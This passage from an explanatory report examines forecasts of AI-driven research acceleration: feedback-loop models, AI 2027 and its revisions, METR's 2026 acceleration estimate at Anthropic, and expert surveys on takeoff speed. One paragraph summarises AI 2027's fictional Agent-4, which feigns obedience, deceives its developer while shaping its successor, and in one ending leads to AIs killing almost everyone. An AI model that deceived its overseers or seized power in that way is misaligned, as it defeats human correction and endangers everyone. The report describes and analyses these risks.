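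Tadepalli's model includes compute for running AI researchers but not for their experiments, so his 49% doesn't account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. The model also has no minimum generation time, so every explosion in it is a finite-time singularity, and the slower explosions that Ord describes can't occur.

### Software, chips and factories

These estimates concern software because its feedback loop is the fastest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that developers can use improved software in further research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. It says the evidence that software alone could produce an explosion is preliminary.

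Davidson and colleagues add two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories and mines that supply them. They roughly estimate how likely each loop is to produce accelerating progress by itself, and how far it could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible increase |
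|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | about 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The slower feedback loops, through hardware research and production, are more likely to produce accelerating growth. Historically, each doubling of research effort on hardware has led to roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, although the gain would be smaller if only the thinking part of that research doubled. In production, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so any improvement in their design would accelerate growth, provided that raw materials don't become too scarce.

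The loops combine into three kinds of explosion. A software explosion uses only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for a software explosion, 75% for an AI-technology explosion and 90% for a full-stack explosion, leaving out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

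An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software and chip design are not enough, and progress starts slowly and becomes extremely fast only as industry expands. In another, a software explosion stops after a thousandfold gain, and the hardware loops take over later. In a third, a large software explosion happens within months and then shortens the delays in the other two loops. They consider Bostrom's fast takeoff of minutes to days very unlikely, because compute is limited and training new models takes time.

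With computing capacity growing at its recent pace, Restrepo's figures implied an economic D of 24 to 42 years. Even a slow industrial expansion, in which robots and automated factories doubled that capacity every year, would shorten D to 13 to 23 years.

The kind of explosion also affects who could take control. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to favour whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company. A full-stack explosion would also depend on mines, power stations and factories in many countries, so control would be more widely spread.

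### What the equations leave out

To predict a date, these models need a starting point, such as the year in which AI can do all the research, and that year has to come from a separate forecast. The example with p = 1.5 reaches its singularity two years after it starts, whether it starts in 2030 or 2060. The speed depends on k as well as on the strength of the feedback. With k = 0.1 instead of 1, the same equation takes 20 years to reach infinity instead of two.

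The models also don't predict what will happen to people. Those in which AI does all the research assume, rather than show, that people are no longer needed for it. Tadepalli instead assumes that there are always some tasks only people can do. Research in his model would stop without people, so an explosion could happen while they were still indispensable to it.

None of these equations has a variable for who directs the research. The curve for A would be the same whether software became a billion times as efficient under the instructions of an elected government or against everyone's wishes.

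## AI 2027 and the acceleration measured in 2026

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, gives the starting date and initial pace that the growth equations leave open. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month from AI that helps with programming to superintelligence at the end of 2027. By November 2026 the scenario could be compared with a measurement from METR, which had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the maker of Claude, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

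### Four milestones in nine months

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* sets four milestones on the route to superintelligence. Each has a date in the scenario and a multiplier for how much faster algorithms improve than they would if people did the research without AI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date | Multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
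| Superhuman coder | the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but much faster and cheaper | March 2027 | 5 | about 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | all AI research as well as the best researcher | August 2027 | 25 | about 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than the best researcher | November 2027 | 250 | about 95 |
| Superintelligence | virtually all cognitive work far better than the best humans | December 2027 | 2,000 | none left |

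With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in five weeks without AI. The forecasters divide the years people would need for each stage by the multiplier, which keeps rising during the stage. Four years of work takes just under ten months at a constant multiplier of 5, or about five months if the multiplier rises smoothly from 5 to 25. By the same calculation, the second stage takes under four months and the third about two, even though each stage would take people much longer than the one before.

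The numbers in the last column are guesses, because nobody has built any of these systems. If all three were ten times too low, the takeoff would last about eight and a half years instead of ten months. The scenario's dates would be badly wrong, but the takeoff would still last much less than a generation.

AI 2027 forecasts when the takeoff will start separately from how long it will take. Its *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, assuming no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption to supply chains. All its forecasts gave a substantial chance of this happening in or before 2027. The takeoff forecast assumes that the coder exists in March 2027 and estimates how long the rest of the takeoff will take. If the coder arrives in 2030, the timelines forecast will have failed, but the takeoff forecast could still be right about the months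 that follow.

A superhuman coder may be useless for teaching or negotiating, so it does not count as human-level AI. In the scenario, human-level AI probably arrives between August and December 2027. AI 2027 is therefore close to Anna's forecast of an early H and a fast takeoff.

### The revisions

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced the two forecasts with a single model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

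The new model also used a different milestone, the automated coder. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The scenario's first predictions came due two months later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at that pace the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Data up to July raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same calculation gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay these dates.

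*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. With a doubling every 4 months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The one-year requirement is his judgement, and nobody has measured what horizon would be enough.

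Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to avoid this problem in August by measuring uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtracted 1 and estimated how fast the remainder doubles. If uplift is 1.5 and the remainder doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. The method still requires a guess about how much uplift an automated coder would provide. Using it shortened their timelines only slightly.

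The largest revision came in November, five days after METR published its findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They now define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

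| Forecast made | Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 | superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 | superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 | superintelligence | December 2027 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | automated coder | 3 to 5 years later than in the AI 2027 model |
| February 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo | from full coding automation to superintelligence | late 2027 to mid-2029, at 65% of the scenario's pace |
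| April 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, looking back | superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The forecasters have returned to their original year, but their confidence in it is recent. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A single report about one company moved the group's forecasts by a year or more, so another could presumably reverse that change. Most of these revisions concern when each milestone will arrive, much more than how long the takeoff will last.

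### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen people, studied internal records of computing power, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

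METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is the researchers' judgement, not a statistical interval.

The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

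The case for acceleration depends heavily on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7, and the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in capability, with Claude Mythos, and growth at the old rate otherwise.

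METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI was mainly assisting researchers and contributing little on its own, but they saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

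METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power, for either training or experiments, that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. This does not establish that no such bottleneck exists. METR looked for eleven weeks, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and it was not confident in its final view.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimates imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7, five months ahead of AI 2027. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, and the contributions multiply, AI's share is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The multipliers in AI 2027 apply only to algorithms, so they can't be compared directly with this figure. Suppose algorithms normally supply half of all progress and computing power the other half. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve 2.4 times as fast to produce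 an overall speed-up of 1.7, which is still about half the multiplier AI 2027 gives a superhuman coder.

### How far to trust the estimate

The benchmark result depends on METR's method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

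The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Research also requires judging which new ideas are worth pursuing, and researchers may argue for months about whether such a judgement was right. AI could therefore improve quickly on the index while improving more slowly at this kind of judgement. The apparent acceleration could also be a return to normal if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly during the baseline period before October 2025.

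METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low: some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, AI may soon take over more research tasks, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact. Good benchmarks are running out in any case. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of public models, concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

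Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The answers could be accurate without contradicting METR. If AI made 55% of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would work only about twice as fast.

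Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that this leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers disagreed about it. The removed evidence may make a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence does, as thezvi believes.

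Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". That report will be most useful if it includes some of the evidence that METR had to leave out, because otherwise it will be no easier to check than METR's.

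In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give notice before the risk becomes high.

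### Why a doubled pace is not a self-sustaining loop

Suppose people and new hardware produce one unit of progress. The better AI that results then helps to produce k more units, those produce k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

With k = 0.5 the total is 2, so AI has doubled the pace, but progress still depends on the original unit. If people stopped contributing and the hardware stopped growing, each round would be half the size of the last and progress would dwindle toward zero. At k = 1 the rounds stay the same size, and above 1 they grow without any outside contribution. This is the threshold in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, and it corresponds to the condition on r in the growth models.

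This formula shows roughly how far METR's estimates are from the threshold. The table assumes that AI causes 80% of each speed-up and that k has stayed steady long enough for the later rounds to take effect.

| Overall speed-up | Part due to AI | k | Increase in k needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.43 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.58 | 1.7 times |

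METR did not make this calculation, and its data are too uncertain to make the exact values reliable. But even a threefold speed-up leaves k well below 1. A loop below the threshold could still be powerful. If k rose to 0.8, progress would be five times as fast as without AI.

Ramez Naam's September essay argued that an intelligence explosion was not imminent and estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength is the same as the table's, his k was between 0.1 and 0.2, which implies that AI was then speeding up progress by 11% to 25%. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a small effect, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate suggests that Naam overestimated how much stronger the feedback would have to be, but the bottom of its range is consistent with his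 lower figure.

Economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion that month with a more detailed model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The model is a diagram of the causes of AI progress, with arrows between them. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which its effect grows when its cause grows by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it, so one low elasticity can hold back a loop whose other elasticities are high. Suppose 1% better AI gives 0.8% more research labour, 1% more labour gives 0.7% more progress on algorithms, and 1% better algorithms gives 0.9% better AI. The product is about 0.5, so the loop amplifies progress but can't sustain an acceleration.

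Their rough calculation with existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be strengthening. Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, the organisation associated with the most alarming measurement of 2026. The paper's finding is compatible with that measurement, but it came out seven weeks before METR's report, and a calculation that included the new estimates would probably give a stronger loop.

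*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why fast progress is poor evidence about the threshold. In its model, as in the growth equations, better AI speeds research up and harder problems slow it down. The basic pace of research, which depends on factors such as staff and money, changes how fast everything happens but not which effect is stronger.

Two imaginary laboratories illustrate the difference between a one-time speedup and continuing acceleration. The first buys a tool that permanently doubles its pace, so each unit of progress takes six months instead of a year. The second needs a year for its first unit, but each unit takes 9% less time than the one before. After ten units the first laboratory is nearly two years ahead. The second finishes its twentieth unit seven months earlier than the first, and its thirtieth more than four years earlier. Comparing their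 speeds at the start would therefore point to the wrong laboratory as the likely source of an explosion.

The paper also points out that delays would postpone when an observer could notice that a loop had crossed the threshold. Training a new model takes months, so the previous year's growth rate would look ordinary for some time after the crossing.

### Benchmarks and research inside companies

Naam returned to the subject in November with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses evidence from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could do in the company's own work at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software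 can mark the answers, whereas real work is messy.

This is good evidence against forecasts that rely on task length, including the AI Futures Project's forecast of April 2026. It is weaker evidence against METR's report on Anthropic, because Naam used little or no Anthropic data. The company had not released any as detailed as OpenAI's. An assistant can also speed up research without completing a long project alone, for instance by writing code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of a day, and Anthropic's staff described this kind of help.

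But Naam's evidence matters for what happens next, because k would probably approach 1 only if AI also took over the messy parts of research. If people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, they will limit the pace of research as everything else speeds up. METR's staff reports of early autonomous work suggest that this limit may ease, although Anthropic's models could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

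### Speed near human level and human relevance

The 2026 evidence bears most directly on how fast AI might improve as it approaches human level. It makes a takeoff of a few years more credible, because one company seems to have doubled its pace while AI was still mostly an assistant. It gives less support to AI 2027's nine-month takeoff, which requires multipliers in the hundreds, whereas METR's estimate for October 2026 was about 2.

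If a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones, people have nearly lost their relevance in research. Lifland and colleagues expect this to happen in 2027. But in October 2026 people still directed the research at Anthropic. If the staff's 12-fold figure is accurate, each remaining human decision would even be more valuable, since more work would depend on it.

METR's measurements cannot be used to date the loss of relevance in the economy. A company's models can improve twice as fast while hospitals, courts and building sites change at their usual pace. Workers' share of income depends on how those employers use AI, which a benchmark index does not measure.

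In AI 2027, the speed of AI progress does little to determine whether humans keep control. *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes OpenBrain turning into a corporation of AIs under "a shrinking number of increasingly sidelined humans". One of its systems, Agent-4, pretends to follow instructions while it prepares to shape its successor. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and by 2030 the AIs have killed almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds obedient systems directed by a small committee of officials and executives. The two endings reach superintelligence within months of each other. Their outcomes differ because of the AIs' goals and how OpenBrain responds when it discovers that Agent-4 has been deceiving it.

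## Surveys that ask about date and speed separately

AI 2027 and its revisions come from a handful of forecasters. Since 2016, AI Impacts has put similar questions to much larger groups by surveying researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues. It asks them when AI will surpass people and, separately, how quickly AI will improve after that.

### The dates

The survey asks some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, so HLMI is harder to reach than human-level AI, which only has to do nearly all cognitive work. Other respondents are asked when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined answers reach a 50% chance.

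| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest wave. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

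The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when ChatGPT was released, and another five years earlier in the 2024 wave. Over the whole series, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18.

Researchers have also moved their dates later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that included people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, so even the same people's forecasts are not very stable.

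### The answers on speed

One speed question asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists and say how likely machines are to be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and within thirty. Another presents a version of Good's argument, in which AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents say how likely the argument is to be broadly right. Neither question mentions a calendar year, so someone who expects HLMI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2100 can give the same answer.

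*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, reported a median 10% chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *2022 AI expert survey results*, AI Impacts' announcement of the second wave, reported a median 60% chance within thirty years. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the medians were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Its respondents expected HLMI around 2040 to 2050, but that survey's definition of HLMI required machines only to match a typical person in most professions.

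Answers on Good's argument have changed less than the dates. In 2016, 51% of respondents thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly right, and in 2022, 54% did. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it was again a little over half of the 299 respondents to the question. The HLMI date moved twelve years earlier between one survey and the next, but researchers' views on what would follow HLMI did not noticeably change.

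This is good evidence that date and speed are separate beliefs, but it is about group averages rather than individual researchers. Researchers who expect early dates might still be more likely to expect a fast takeoff, even if neither average affects the other over time. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect some link, since a person's view of how capability grows affects when they expect superintelligence.

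Taken at face value, the speed answers fit Boris better than Anna. A typical respondent thinks machines are unlikely to become vastly superior to people within two years, and somewhat more likely than not to do so within thirty. This moderately supports a D of less than a generation. Thirty years is slightly longer than the 25-year bound, but people could lose their relevance to machines that are only somewhat better than they are, and HLMI already requires machines to be better and cheaper at everything.

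### How wording changes the answers

The two date columns in the table can't both be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest wave it is 56 years later.

Respondents to the survey were asked when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggests that a short lag could come from expensive robots, legal constraints or a preference for dealing with people. These are good reasons for employers to adopt machines slowly, but the survey question was not about adoption.

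A better explanation may be that the two questions make people think of different things. "Every task" is abstract, whereas the occupations version first asks about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and about the job the respondent expects machines to take over last. After answering those questions, the respondent is probably imagining the hardest case. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts itself considers the size of the gap unexplained.

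The gap between HLMI in 2042 and the end of human work in 2098 is not an estimate of D. Different people answered the two questions, and none of them said that human work would last 56 years after HLMI.

AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The second wording tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts also fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Averaging can make a single date misleading. If half the respondents were certain HLMI would arrive by 2035 and the rest were certain it would not arrive before 2095, the averaged curve would stay at 50% between those years.

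AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range. Combining answers to the 2023 questions about tasks and occupations, it puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. This 55-year range reflects what the surveyed researchers believe much more fairly than the single year 2047.

### Who answered, and when

Only a tenth of those invited answered the latest wave. A low response rate can bias the results, though it doesn't always. Suppose 30% of researchers expect HLMI soon and 16% of them respond, while only 8% of the others do. The overall response rate is about 10%, but people who expect HLMI soon make up 46% of respondents. Commenters on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 wave debated whether researchers who worry about AI were overrepresented in this way.

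The sample is probably also biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are likely to be underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts draws on. AI Impacts also went from two conferences in 2022 to six venues in 2023, so a different mix of people may account for part of the twelve-year drop.

The respondents gave the 2042 date before nearly all of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so a survey today might well produce an earlier date. The earlier speed answers were stable, so there is little reason to expect speed answers to change as much.

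A recent poll is fresher but much smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes how the site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. It asked separately about artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and AI that improves itself:

| Answer | AGI | Recursive self-improvement | Superintelligence |
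|---|---|---|---|
| exists already | 22.3% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| will never exist | 3.9% | 2.9% | not reported |

At least a few respondents must think that AI began improving itself before it became generally intelligent, which means the feedback loop can start before H. The poll defines AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. This definition is fairly easy to meet, which helps explain why nearly a quarter of respondents think AGI has arrived, while AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI decades away.

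### Laboratories and universities

Surveys record what researchers expect but little of their reasoning. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies and four others had previously. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

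Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research projects. Nearly all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural result, but they differed widely on when it would happen and how quickly. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. In 16 interviews, however, participants doubted that growth would be explosive, for technical reasons such as a shortage of computing power or data.

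Participants disagreed most clearly about the route to automated research. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out experiments from choosing which ones are worth doing, and they often expected choosing to be harder for AI. A doctoral student argued that even experts with decades of experience can't reliably tell which ideas will prove important.

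One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe, so the disagreement was not simply between optimistic companies and sceptical universities.

Participants offered competing explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail and their managers encouraged discussion of self-improvement. An academic said colleagues might think him a crackpot for raising it. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Both explanations are plausible, and 25 interviews can't show which matters more.

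The sample also can't establish how common each view is, so the interviews are more useful for showing why researchers disagree. Ten participants came through personal contacts and referrals, and the others through publications and workshops close to the subject. One author developed the categories alone, and an AI system, Claude, sorted participants' positions for the charts.

### A panel with a demanding definition

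The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

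The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. A forecaster who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, half of the 80% chance that it arrives this century.

The panel's forecasts for particular tasks have nearer dates. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The date was 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR added results for Claude Mythos Preview only towards the end of the survey, so many participants had probably answered without seeing them.

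The phrase "most panellists would agree" also affects what the answers mean. In *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a forum discussion of an earlier survey, commenters objected that the institute had reported this kind of answer as an ordinary probability, and the institute corrected the wording. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, which is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 4% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That expert would predict a share of about 23%, nearly six times their own probability of rapid progress.

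The AGI question also doesn't cover what happens after AGI. A panellist can answer 2050 whether they expect superintelligence a week later or not at all, so we can't infer D from the date.

### The nearest question to human relevance

None of these surveys asks directly when people will stop mattering. AI Impacts' question about occupations comes closest for economic relevance, but machines could be able to do every job while people still earned wages, as in Restrepo's model. Field and colleagues didn't ask about relevance as such, though the loss of human relevance or employment came up as a worry in six interviews. One professor concluded that "you become irrelevant" because AI companies would need fewer researchers once AI improved itself.

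The closest question about control is AI Impacts' question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts asks this in several ways, and its *FAQ* argues that the similar results make the finding robust. In 2023, the median was 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the fourth.

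The higher figure came from a version that specified human inability to control AI as the cause. A catastrophe with one specified cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause, so a twofold difference could come from wording alone. An open-ended question can make the concern look much smaller. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The two findings are compatible, because people can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something more likely.

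The question would not measure D even if it were perfectly worded, because it doesn't cover how long after HLMI people would lose power, and it counts only outcomes about as bad as extinction. A researcher who expected machines to make every important decision from 2050, but to treat people kindly, could reasonably answer zero.

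## Accounts of transformative AI that drop part of the claim

Someone can expect AI to change the world as much as farming did and still reject part of the Singularity hypothesis. Holden Karnofsky's concept of transformative AI does not specify what happens to humans. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even without an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, expect very fast progress but think people can stay in charge.

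### Transformative AI

Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a term that described AI by its effects instead of its resemblance to a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if at least one of these is true:

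- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of world wages, for about what people cost.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, but he didn't say how quickly AI would improve afterwards. He also allowed for many routes to it, including systems that surpass people in only a few fields. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that older terms such as "human-level AI" imply that human-like or very general systems deserve most of the concern.

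People now use the term "transformative AI" loosely. According to *Defining unpacking transformative AI*, some apply it to changes on the scale of electricity, and others only to changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy published a note to clarify that it meant an extremely large change.

AI could meet Karnofsky's definition and the Singularity hypothesis could still be false. Suppose that in 2035 an AI that can design materials and drugs but can't run a meeting gives the world cheap clean power and cures for most diseases. Output per person grows tenfold by 2080, and historians rank the change with the industrial revolution. Human-level AI arrives in 2050. In 2110 people still choose what to research, earn half of all income and decide the major political questions. AI has been transformative since 2035, but D is more than 60 years.

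If human-level AI never came in this example, the world would be just as transformed, but the hypothesis would be untested.

The wage test is also compatible with humans staying relevant, because it refers to the tasks of 2016. Two centuries ago most people worked on the land. Machines have since taken over most of that work in rich countries, and people there now do jobs that few farmers could have imagined. If AI did most of the work of 2016, people might again move to new jobs, or AI might be able to do those jobs too. Karnofsky's definition doesn't favour either outcome.

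### AI as normal technology

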